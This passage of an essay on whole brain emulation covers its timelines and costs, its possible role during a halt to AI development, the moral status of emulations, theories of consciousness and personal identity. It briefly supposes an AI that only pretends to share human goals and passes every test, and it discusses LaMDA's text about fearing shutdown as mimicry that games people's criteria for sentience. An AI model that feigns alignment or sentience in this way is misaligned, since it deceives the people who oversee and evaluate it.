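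The second case is much harder. According to Schons, the best optical recordings measure a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and about 17 trillion in a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that the capacity to collect such data has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If that continued, recording a whole brain at this rate would become possible in about 40 years for a mouse and 85 years for a human.

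Even those dates assume that the trend can continue, which physical limits on recording from living brains may prevent. The same summary predicts that modellers of mammals will have to extrapolate from partial recordings. That might work if real brains resemble Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulated networks, which needed recordings from only a few well-chosen neurons once the wiring was known. But the patient would still need brain surgery and a long series of recordings, all before anyone knew which neurons to choose.

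If static brain structure isn't enough for emulation, emulations are very unlikely to come before other advanced AI. Even if it is enough, emulation is a long way behind and would have to overtake other AI development.

### The race in late 2026

No one has emulated a mammal's brain. The Allen Institute said in May 2026 that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could be three to eight years away. Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. The institute's example, a column of the visual cortex, has 230,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the mouse brain's total. Meanwhile, AI systems are already doing a growing share of the research used to build their successors.

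On Schons's optimistic timetable, if an emulation of a small animal succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. The human dates are for a generic brain. In 2014, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* described the project as far outside the capabilities of the time.

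Progress is slow partly because few people work on brain emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are pursuing it directly. Spending on the scale of the AI industry's could make emulation arrive sooner, but backers would have to commit the money soon, and a field this small would need years to train people and build laboratories.

AI might speed up the work, but Schons doubts that it will speed up every part. Tracing neurons in images is a digital task, and software has already made it much faster. Fixing, staining and imaging tissue takes as long as the chemistry and the instruments require. The process also has dozens of interdependent steps, so making one step much faster may only move the delay to the next.

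Some supporters of emulation now accept that other AI will probably come first. The online post *Digital people could make AI safer* gives emulations only a small chance of arriving first. It suggests that the neuroscience might be useful sooner in other ways, such as through brain-computer interfaces that help people work on alignment. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI, and now gives more weight to its value for science and medicine.

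### If advanced AI comes first

If other AI comes before emulations, that may be better for people whose brains are preserved than for AI safety. Very capable AI could take over the tracing, design the experiments and write the models, leaving only the steps that involve physical tissue. The 2026 analysis estimates how long those steps would take if AI could already do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.

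| Step | Estimated time | Why AI can't remove the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with experience, from cells grown in a laboratory | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and compare it with real mice | 2 to 4 months | Each correction requires another round of scanning and testing |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | The chemical preparation takes weeks, and the imaging needs tens of thousands of microscopes |

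Each step depends on the one before it, and together they take 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months is possible if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion, but that more than a year is more likely.

The first row is the most uncertain. To learn the rules, a laboratory would stimulate a neuron of a known type, wait, fix it and measure what had changed. Each measurement destroys the cell, and nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. A million might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The mouse test may also be too short. Checking that an emulation keeps its character over a year takes a year, unless the emulation can run faster than a real brain.

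A year or two makes little difference to someone whose brain is already in storage. They don't need to live until the technology is ready, and a chemically fixed brain at −32 °C should change very little in a few decades. Waiting is also safer than being scanned early, because a scan destroys the brain. If technicians later find that they should have labelled another protein, they can't go back. Someone in storage can wait while others scan mice, and then monkeys, until the method works.

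More powerful AI could read faint traces that people can't, and might reconnect broken axons using clues nobody has thought of. But it couldn't recover information that decay had erased, so the quality of preservation would still limit what it could do.

Waiting also leaves preserved people dependent on how the AI transition turns out. Somebody has to keep the freezers running, and whoever controls the AI must be willing to use it to emulate the preserved brains. A person who expects AI to go badly has less reason to pay for preservation, even if the chemistry works well.

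### Would anyone still need emulations?

Emulations that arrive after advanced AI would have to compete with it. The same analysis estimates that running one human emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Most of these chips would hold the changing state of the brain's synapses in memory. At $2 an hour per chip, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

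The emulation could run at most about five times faster than a real brain, because all its chips must exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. An hour of an emulated person's work would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. All the AI chips that forecasters expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 such emulations, far fewer than in the economy Hanson describes.

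Cheaper hardware would help emulations compete with people, but not with AI, which would run on the same hardware. If the cost of computing fell 40-fold, an emulation running at five times human speed would cost about the same per hour of work as the professional.

Engineers might also shrink an emulation by training a smaller neural network to copy its behaviour. But a network trained only to match outputs is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. It might sound like the person for a few minutes but behave differently over a year, so it would lose the one property that made the emulation trustworthy.

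The remaining uses are those that require a particular human being. A person might want to be emulated in order to go on living, even if the emulation couldn't outperform a language model. Some people have also suggested studying an emulation as a working example of human values. According to the analysis, interviews, experiments with living volunteers and language models trained on human writing could supply most of the same information sooner and without killing anyone.

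### Emulation during a halt to AI development

The strongest argument for emulation as a safety measure assumes that the world has agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. Researchers would still have to solve alignment during the halt, and fast emulations of good researchers could help. Emulations would also no longer need to arrive before that AI does.

Defenders also argue that progress in emulation is easier to check than progress in alignment. Researchers can compare an emulated mouse with real mice, then move on to monkeys. An emulated mouse is also unlikely to take over the world if it goes wrong. An AI that only pretends to share human goals, however, may pass every test. Some people would rather use a halt in AI development to raise a generation of more intelligent humans through genetics. That would take decades to show results, while an emulation could be tested on the day it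 started running.

An emulation might not have to stay accurate for long. One proposal is to start many copies from the same snapshot, let each work for a limited time, and have it leave notes for the next. Runs of 30 seconds would almost certainly be too short for research. People who have debated the idea think several hours might be enough and a month probably would be, but a copy would have to form new memories to work for a month.

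The 2026 analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research now, before AI can do the work, would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months. The gain is small because advanced AI would later redo most of the research.

That would matter only if the halt collapsed in the short interval between the earlier and the later date. Suppose that emulations take *T* months to build, that the money saves Δ months, and that the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The probability that it collapses in that interval is approximately

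h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when *h* equals 1/*T*, where it is Δ/(eT), or 0.9 percent with Δ = 0.3 and *T* = 12. The author uses 0.3 percent because the actual risk of collapse is unlikely to be exactly the one that makes speed most valuable. The rest of the calculation consists of guesses.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The money makes the difference between emulations arriving before and after the halt collapses | 0.3% |
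| Copies of trusted people provide a safety benefit that nothing cheaper does | 10% |
| The world manages to agree on a halt, given the above | 10% |
| Fall in the risk of existential catastrophe if emulations arrive in time | 10 percentage points |

The product of these is three in a million. The author concludes that the spending is probably not worthwhile, although the first $10 million might be.

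The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that emulations take only 12 months to build. That is plausible if AI can already do the neuroscience when the halt begins and people are still allowed to use it. If governments stopped AI before it could do the neuroscience, human researchers would have to do most of the work, which could take decades, and today's research would not become obsolete. If emulation then took 20 years and $100 million saved one of those years, the formula's maximum would be 1.8 percent, twice as high as before. Raising the two 10 percent guesses to 30 percent as well would make the result 18 times as high as the original. But a 20-year halt would be much harder to sustain than a one-year halt.

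The objection from partial knowledge is also strongest during a halt. To build an emulation that can learn, researchers would have to implement the brain's learning rules on a computer, which is the kind of discovery a halt is meant to prevent. Governments would need to decide who could do this research and keep the results from spreading, but work that small groups can do with modest computers is hard to police.

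Preserving brains doesn't raise this problem, because a laboratory can chemically fix a brain and store it without learning anything about how the cortex works. Critics disagree about whether publishing detailed maps of brains would be safe. A government that wanted to keep emulation possible could therefore fund better preservation during a halt and postpone research on the brain's learning rules until it had decided whom to trust with the results.

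## The moral status of emulations

Running many short-lived copies of a trusted researcher during a halt in AI development might be wrong even if it worked. If emulations have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake and others can wrong them, this plan would create thousands of people and then end their lives. Otherwise, shutting down the copies would be no worse than closing a program.

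The usual argument that emulations have moral status rests on three premises:

1. Copying: an emulation has the same causal organisation as the original brain.
2. Consciousness: anything with the causal organisation of a conscious brain is itself conscious.
3. Status: conscious beings have moral status.

### What preserved brains can show

Experiments on preservation, scanning and modelling bear on the premise that a brain's organisation can be copied. Traceable tissue and fly models that correctly predict behaviour suggest that someone could copy it, while the simulated flies whose smell neurons fired far too often suggest that nobody has done so yet. But none of these results shows whether a copied organisation, even a perfect one, would be enough for consciousness.

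Patients who wake up after circulatory arrest regain consciousness even though their brain activity had stopped. Their recovery is consistent with either view, because they kept both their living neurons and the way those neurons were organised.

The copying premise also depends on how much detail counts as "organisation". Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) gives an example from the worm *C. elegans*. One part of a single neuron's axon tracks the position of the worm's head, another part tracks the strength of a smell, and the neuron combines the two to steer. A point neuron has no parts, so it can't do this the way the worm does.

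Modellers would probably notice that omission because their worm would steer badly, but other omissions might never affect behaviour. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes an objection by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that consciousness might come from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation that copied only what each neuron sends and receives could behave perfectly and still lack consciousness.

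Chomanski also quotes Sandberg's view that emulation research can test its own assumptions. It can test assumptions such as scale separation, since a model that leaves out too much detail will behave wrongly. But it is hard to see how it could test functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation and not on what the system is made of. A successful emulation would behave the same way whether or not functionalism was true.

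### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known defence of the consciousness premise. He points out that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either. Because there is no known difference between them that matters, he thinks people should assume that both can.

A thought experiment supports this. Suppose surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a tiny device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. They then replace the rest one by one. The person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers sees three things that could happen to the person's consciousness as the neurons are replaced.

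- It could vanish at a single replacement. Surgeons could then repeat that step in smaller stages, swapping parts of the neuron one by one, until either the change became gradual or one minute part made the difference between a full mental life and none.
- It could fade. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while still describing colours, and would sincerely believe that nothing had changed.
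- It could stay the same throughout.

Chalmers considers what would happen to consciousness if a brain's neurons were gradually replaced with functional equivalents. He finds it very hard to believe that consciousness would suddenly disappear or gradually fade, which leaves the possibility that it remains throughout. If it does, the fully replaced brain is conscious too.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, goes further and argues that the copy would have the same kind of experiences as the original. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's visual cortex produced blue experiences where the original produced red ones. Surgeons could install it next to the original, with a switch between the two. Each flip would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue or back, but the person would notice nothing, because both circuits affect the rest of the brain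 in the same way.

Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person couldn't be so wrong about their own experience. A critic can reply that, in the thought experiment, the devices make the person say, and perhaps believe, that nothing has changed, whatever happens to their experience, so their testimony is worthless as evidence. Still, anyone who rejects the consciousness premise must accept that a clear-headed person could fail to notice losing most of their own mind, which is strange but not contradictory.

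The thought experiment also differs from a real emulation. The surgeons' devices sit where the neurons were and act directly on their neighbours. In an ordinary computer, each neuron is a set of numbers in memory, and a processor updates the neurons in turn. Chalmers thinks the argument still works if the replacement parts run on a distant computer connected by radio, but some theories of consciousness imply that this physical difference is crucial.

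### Theories on which an emulation might feel nothing

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ is roughly how much more a system's physical parts determine their own past and future states when acting together than when acting separately. Tononi and Koch (2015) conclude from this theory that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain.

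This is because each transistor in an ordinary chip affects only a few others at a time, and the same circuits do the arithmetic for one neuron after another. The circuits are arranged the same way whether the chip is emulating a brain or adding up invoices. By the theory's measure, such a chip breaks up into many tiny systems, each with almost no consciousness.

The dispute over whether an emulation would be conscious is partly about what "causal organisation" means. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation requires the model to move from one state to the next by a rule that matches the brain's, which an ordinary computer can do. Integrated information theory also requires physical parts that act on one another as neurons do. A functionalist can reply that the computer stores a neuron's voltage in a physical memory cell, and that changing this value changes other memory cells, even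 if the effect passes through a processor.

In *Proust among the Machines* (2019), the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, contrasts it with global workspace theory. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. The idea goes back to computer programs of the 1970s that shared a common store of information called a blackboard. If the theory is right, an emulation that reproduced this sharing would be conscious, whatever hardware it ran on.

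Under integrated information theory, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the hardware that runs it. An emulation on neuromorphic hardware, whose physical circuits are wired like a brain, would have feelings, but the same emulation on an ordinary computer would not. Both would report the same feelings, so interviewing them could not reveal the difference. The theory also implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a person. Its supporters accept this result, but many critics take it as a sign that the theory's measure of consciousness is wrong.

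The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself and would die if it stopped, whereas a chip does nothing to maintain itself. Seth expects machine consciousness to become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and an emulation is very much like a brain but not much like a living thing.

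A functionalist would ask what being alive adds to consciousness. If a neuron's metabolism affects its signals, an emulation can include the effect. If it doesn't, the person couldn't notice any change when a device with no metabolism replaced the neuron. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone's consciousness could fade or change without their noticing. Seth could answer that a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

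John Searle argues in *Can Computers Think* that programs only rearrange symbols, and that rearranging symbols doesn't give them meaning. He also argues that simulating a process is different from producing it, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. If the mind were just a program, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills could have a mind, which Searle thinks is absurd.

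Chalmers agrees with Searle that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend only on organisation, while others, like wetness, depend on the material. The storm example doesn't show which kind of property consciousness is. Searle's argument also doesn't rule out all artificial minds, since he accepts that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

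| View | An emulation on an ordinary computer | The same model on brain-like circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious | Conscious |
| Global workspace theory | Conscious, if it reproduces the workspace | Conscious, if it reproduces the workspace |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness | Could be conscious |
| Seth's biological view | Unlikely to be conscious | Somewhat more likely, but still not alive |
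| Searle's view | Not conscious just because it runs the program | Depends on whether the circuits have the brain's causal powers |

No experiment has decided between these views. Even the most direct one, building an emulation and asking it whether it has feelings, wouldn't do so. It would be unreasonable to be nearly certain either way. Birch calls it a "realistic possibility" that copying everything needed for an animal's behaviour would also recreate its feelings.

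### From consciousness to moral status

The status premise is the least controversial of the three, but philosophers dispute it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note in a review essay that some philosophers think a being can have moral status without consciousness and others think consciousness isn't enough. They also point out that if everything is conscious, as panpsychists believe, then either everything has moral status or consciousness doesn't guarantee it.

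Consciousness may not be enough for moral status, because a being might see colours without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant, and it would be hard to say how anyone could harm it. Many philosophers therefore prefer sentience, which in Birch's usage means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status* (2022) defends this standard against the complaint that nobody can tell which beings meet it. It argues that people know more about some beings than others and can act reasonably on partial evidence.

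If functionalism is right, an accurate emulation of a person or a mouse would pass either test, because the original could suffer. The choice of test matters more for an emulated piece of cortex, which might have some kind of experience but be unable to suffer.

Other philosophers base moral status on having goals, plans or relationships. An emulated person would have those in at least some sense even if it felt nothing. So siding with Koch or Seth about consciousness isn't enough to show that deleting an emulated person is harmless.

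In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if there is a relevant difference between them, and that some possible AIs wouldn't differ from humans in any relevant way. By the same reasoning, critics who deny an emulated person the moral status of the original have to name a relevant difference between the two. Running on silicon doesn't seem relevant in itself, and neither does having begun as a copy. A lack of consciousness would be relevant, but critics who claim that emulations lack it have to reject the copying premise or the consciousness premise.

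### Emulations and chatbots as evidence

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. LaMDA had produced text about a deep fear of being turned off. Birch thinks text like this is not evidence of feelings, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about emotions, and can produce a convincing description of fear whether or not they feel any. Birch calls this the gaming problem. A system that has information about what persuades people can meet their criteria for sentience without being sentient.

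Machines simpler than a brain emulation can also appear to be in pain. Researchers at Imperial College London built robotic patients whose faces make pained expressions in response to pressure, so that doctors can practise using the right amount of force. Someone who didn't know this might be horrified, but the expressions aren't evidence of pain, because programmers put them there.

Birch argues that the gaming problem doesn't arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals. Suppose an emulated fly tended its wounds, avoided places where something had hurt it, and accepted more harm to reach food when it was hungrier. If the modellers had copied the fly's wiring and hadn't added these behaviours themselves, mimicry couldn't explain them, because a fly's brain contains no information about what humans find convincing. The best explanation would be that the emulation produces the behaviours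 the same way a fly does. Whether a computer that works this way could feel anything would still depend on the consciousness premise.

An emulated person is a more complicated case, because the original may have read a lot about consciousness. If the emulation said it was conscious, it would do so for the same internal reasons as the original, unlike a chatbot. But an accurate emulation would say so whether or not it felt anything. Its statement would therefore be good evidence that the copying had worked, but little evidence about whether it was conscious.

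Even this advantage disappears when something other than the copied brain produces the behaviour. If Eon Systems gave its fly a trained controller for flinching, like the ones that move its legs, the flinch would be no better evidence than the robotic patient's grimace. The same would be true if modellers used a language model to supply an emulated person's missing speech, or trained a smaller network to imitate the emulation's answers.

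Tuning has a similar but weaker effect. Shiu and colleagues tuned their fly model to produce its response to sugar, so that response couldn't count as a success. For the same reason, a sign of pain couldn't count as evidence if modellers had tuned for it. A team that wants signs of pain to count as evidence would have to leave them out of the tuning and write down in advance which ones it will look for.

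Selecting between models can also game the criteria, even if nobody trains them to be persuasive. Suppose each faulty emulation has a 1 percent chance of convincing the dead person's family, and a company builds 300 of them with different guesses for the missing parameters. If the chances are independent, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one would convince the family, and they would see only that one.

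### Fly models, pieces of cortex and damaged people

Nobody has yet built an emulation accurate enough for the argument to fully apply, so the immediate questions are about models that copy a brain partially or inaccurately.

An emulation's lifelike behaviour is a poor guide to how much of the brain it copies. In 2014 OpenWorm put an early version of its worm model into a Lego robot with a sonar sensor for a nose. Nobody had programmed the robot's behaviour, yet it stopped when something stimulated its nose and moved forward or back when something activated its touch sensors. A magazine headline announced that scientists had put a worm's mind in a robot's body, but the model was very crude.

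Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence establishes a realistic possibility of feeling that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and an "investigation priority" if it falls short of that but deserves further research. Insects are candidates. The worm is only an investigation priority, so even a perfect emulation of it wouldn't be a candidate on current evidence. An emulated insect would be a candidate if it showed the same pattern of behaviour that made the living insect one.

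Today's fly models don't come close to that. Asis's model, which learned from simulated punishment, comes closer to showing a sign of sentience, because learning to avoid harm is one of the behaviours researchers look for. But Asis built the learning in by hand, so the result provides little evidence about whether the fly's own wiring produces anything like displeasure.

Emulations of pieces of a mammal's brain are harder to judge, because there is no whole animal whose behaviour one could compare with the model's. The closest comparison is lab-grown brain organoids. *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate* (Birch, 2024) starts from the agreement that brain-dead people aren't sentient. Current organoids lack a working brainstem, the part that keeps the rest of the brain awake, so Birch is sceptical that they feel anything, though there are early signs that future ones might. An emulated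 column of visual cortex also lacks a brainstem.

The lack of a brainstem is a weaker reason to rule out sentience in a model of an isolated cortical column than in an organoid. The brainstem releases chemicals that change how readily cortical neurons fire, and modellers routinely set their neurons' parameters to match an awake brain. These settings may supply some of the effect of a brainstem without emulating one, though that doesn't make the modelled column likely to be sentient.

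The number of neurons in a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious either. CyberChild, Rodney Cotterill's simulation of an infant, had only 21 neurons in each brain region but connected many regions into a crude whole. If global workspace theory is right, a small model like this could come closer to consciousness than a detailed model of a single column of cortex. Birch finds it troubling that some leading theories seem to allow consciousness in very simple programs, and thinks this may be a sign that the theories are immature.

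The most serious cases would be faulty emulations of people. Brains that reach the fixative late may have gaps in their wiring, and modellers would have to guess many of the values that a scan doesn't show. Such an emulation would fail the copying premise because it wouldn't have the original person's organisation, but it would still be organised much like a human brain. If organisation is what matters, it might be conscious and confused, or in pain, much as a person with a brain injury can be.

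Errors in an emulation's pain circuits might cause severe pain with no injury, because a circuit that excites itself can greatly amplify small errors. If the faults also affected speech or movement, the emulation might have no way to report the pain. Its silence would then be weak evidence that nothing was wrong, and the team would have to look at the activity in the pain circuits directly.

Many of these failures would probably occur before the first success. If a team ran 1,000 trial versions for ten minutes of simulated time each, it would create about a week of experience in total, possibly all of it distressing. The brain donor may have agreed to this risk, but if a faulty copy is a new person, the donor's consent doesn't cover the copy.

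### Taking precautions

While it remains uncertain whether emulations have moral status, *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes treating an emulated animal as if it had the same mental life as the original unless there is good reason to think otherwise. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would then be wrong to run on an emulated mouse.

In some ways, this rule is easier to follow with emulations than with animals. In experiments that aren't about pain, a modeller can switch off the pain circuits completely, without side effects. Death is also less final. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes "partial deaths", in which a destroyed emulation is restored from a backup and loses only the memories made since that backup.

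Birch's approach requires evidence that a system is a sentience candidate before society takes precautions, which should then be proportionate to the risk. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) describes this as replacing the question of whether a system is sentient with a more practical one. Sandberg's rule, applied strictly, might already cover today's fly models, depending on how accurate a model must be to count as an emulation. Birch's approach would not cover them until they behaved much more like flies.

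Birch also thinks regulation should come before the technology, because a breakthrough could arrive suddenly. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has gone further and called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Birch takes the idea seriously but thinks it may be stricter than necessary. A ban limited to the clearest routes to sentience would cover emulations of insects and mice but not the language models that most people argue about.

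The main objection to both proposals is that they would burden useful research on the basis of slight evidence. Nobody has shown that any program feels anything, and according to several serious theories, an emulation running on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. Emulated animals could also replace many real ones in experiments, and a laboratory that found the rules for emulations too strict might go back to using mice, which certainly suffer.

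*Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* describes the opposing argument that a very bad possible outcome justifies acting on weaker evidence than usual. That argument needs a limit, because someone can raise a doubt about almost anything. Birch's requirement that a precaution be proportionate provides one.

Numbers can help researchers decide what is proportionate. Suppose an experiment would use 100 mice, and a cautious researcher thinks an emulated mouse has a 10 percent chance of being sentient. If each run would be as unpleasant for a sentient emulation as the real procedure is for a mouse, emulations are the better choice until the number of runs passes 1,000. A laboratory rarely uses that many mice by accident, but a computer can complete that many runs overnight. This is why Birch worries about researchers experimenting on emulations "without limit". Recording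 and limiting the number of runs would address much of this worry with little effort.

Assuming the most about moral status is much more expensive for human emulations. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes Sandberg's warning that if ending a person's life would be wrong, so would ending their emulation's. Laboratories could then accumulate faulty emulations as permanent "patients". Running each one on today's chips would cost an estimated $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

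The moral problem of creating an emulation that suffers looks less daunting if pausing it isn't the same as killing it. A laboratory could save the emulation's state, stop it, and restart it when someone knew how to repair the fault. The saved state would take up a few petabytes. The emulation would experience nothing in the meantime, like a patient during circulatory arrest. Pausing it would amount to killing it only if nobody ever restarted it, so the duty to the emulation would become a duty to keep the data and keep looking for a repair.

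Someone would also have to enforce these duties. Chomanski argues that emulations would be extremely vulnerable, because anyone with access to the computer could alter, copy or delete them. Young children are similarly dependent on others, but they grow out of it. Chomanski doubts that licences or ethics boards would protect emulations well, because the people running these systems have their own interests. Chomanski suggests letting emulated people earn money and choose among competing protection agencies. This would not help an emulated mouse, or an emulated person too damaged to choose. For animals, Chomanski suggests allowing outsiders to sue on their behalf.

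Precautions of this kind wouldn't affect research on preservation or connectomes, because a fixed brain has no activity, and neither does a wiring diagram that nobody is running.

### Would the emulation be the preserved person?

An emulation could be conscious, and matter as much as anyone, without being the person whose brain was scanned. Chalmers illustrates this with a molecule-for-molecule twin of a person. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but the original still dies if killed, even though the twin survives. So personal identity doesn't depend only on organisation, even if consciousness does.

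Philosophers disagree about what identity depends on. The table shows what the main views imply for a preserved brain, assuming the emulation is accurate and conscious.

| View | What survival requires | One emulation | Two emulations from the same scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living brain or body | A new person | Two new people |
| Psychological | Memories and character that continue in the right way | The preserved person | A puzzle, since two different people can't both be identical to one |
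| Closest continuer | Being the closest successor to the original | The preserved person | Possibly neither, because they tie |
| Fission | Psychological continuity, which can branch | The person survives | The person survives as both |
| Further fact | Something beyond physical and psychological facts | Impossible to tell from the evidence | Impossible to tell from the evidence |

The case against surviving as an emulation begins with a scan that leaves the original alive. Suppose a machine scans Dave harmlessly and starts an emulation. The biological Dave still has Dave's house and friends, and most people would call the emulation a copy. If the emulation is only a copy while Dave is alive, it is odd to think that killing him would turn it into Dave.

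The case for survival again uses gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced 1 percent of Dave's brain each month, it would be hard to name a month in which he died. They could do the same over hours, minutes or seconds. If he survives each of these, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive replacing the whole brain at once. Critics can answer that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship that gets new planks one at a time may stay the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is a different ship.

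Chalmers leans towards the view that a person would survive being emulated, but he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent towards a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, 38 percent thought the traveller would survive and 31 percent thought the traveller would die.

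At the workshop after the pig brain award, Wiley defended a version of the fission view called branching identity. Hayworth argued that people feel they have survived sleep or anaesthesia only because their memories are still there when they wake, so preservation has to keep memory. On that view, there is no hidden fact about whether an imperfect copy is the same person. Some participants suggested treating survival as a matter of degree, which would suit a brain that lost some of its wiring before fixation.

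Recovery from circulatory arrest rules out the common argument that a person cannot survive a halt in brain activity. If that were true, surgeons who stop a patient's circulation would be killing the patient and waking up a replacement, which hardly anyone believes. But these patients keep the same living brain, so someone with a biological theory of personal identity can accept that they survive and still deny that an emulation is the person whose brain was emulated.

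The disagreement affects how people might choose to be preserved. Chalmers is most confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and he compares restarting a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. Chemical fixation makes both gradual uploading and restarting the brain impossible. A client who thinks survival requires the same living brain would have a reason to prefer vitrification without fixation, even though nobody has shown that a whole brain's connections can still be traced after vitrification, while someone who thinks memory and character are enough would have a reason to prefer fixation.
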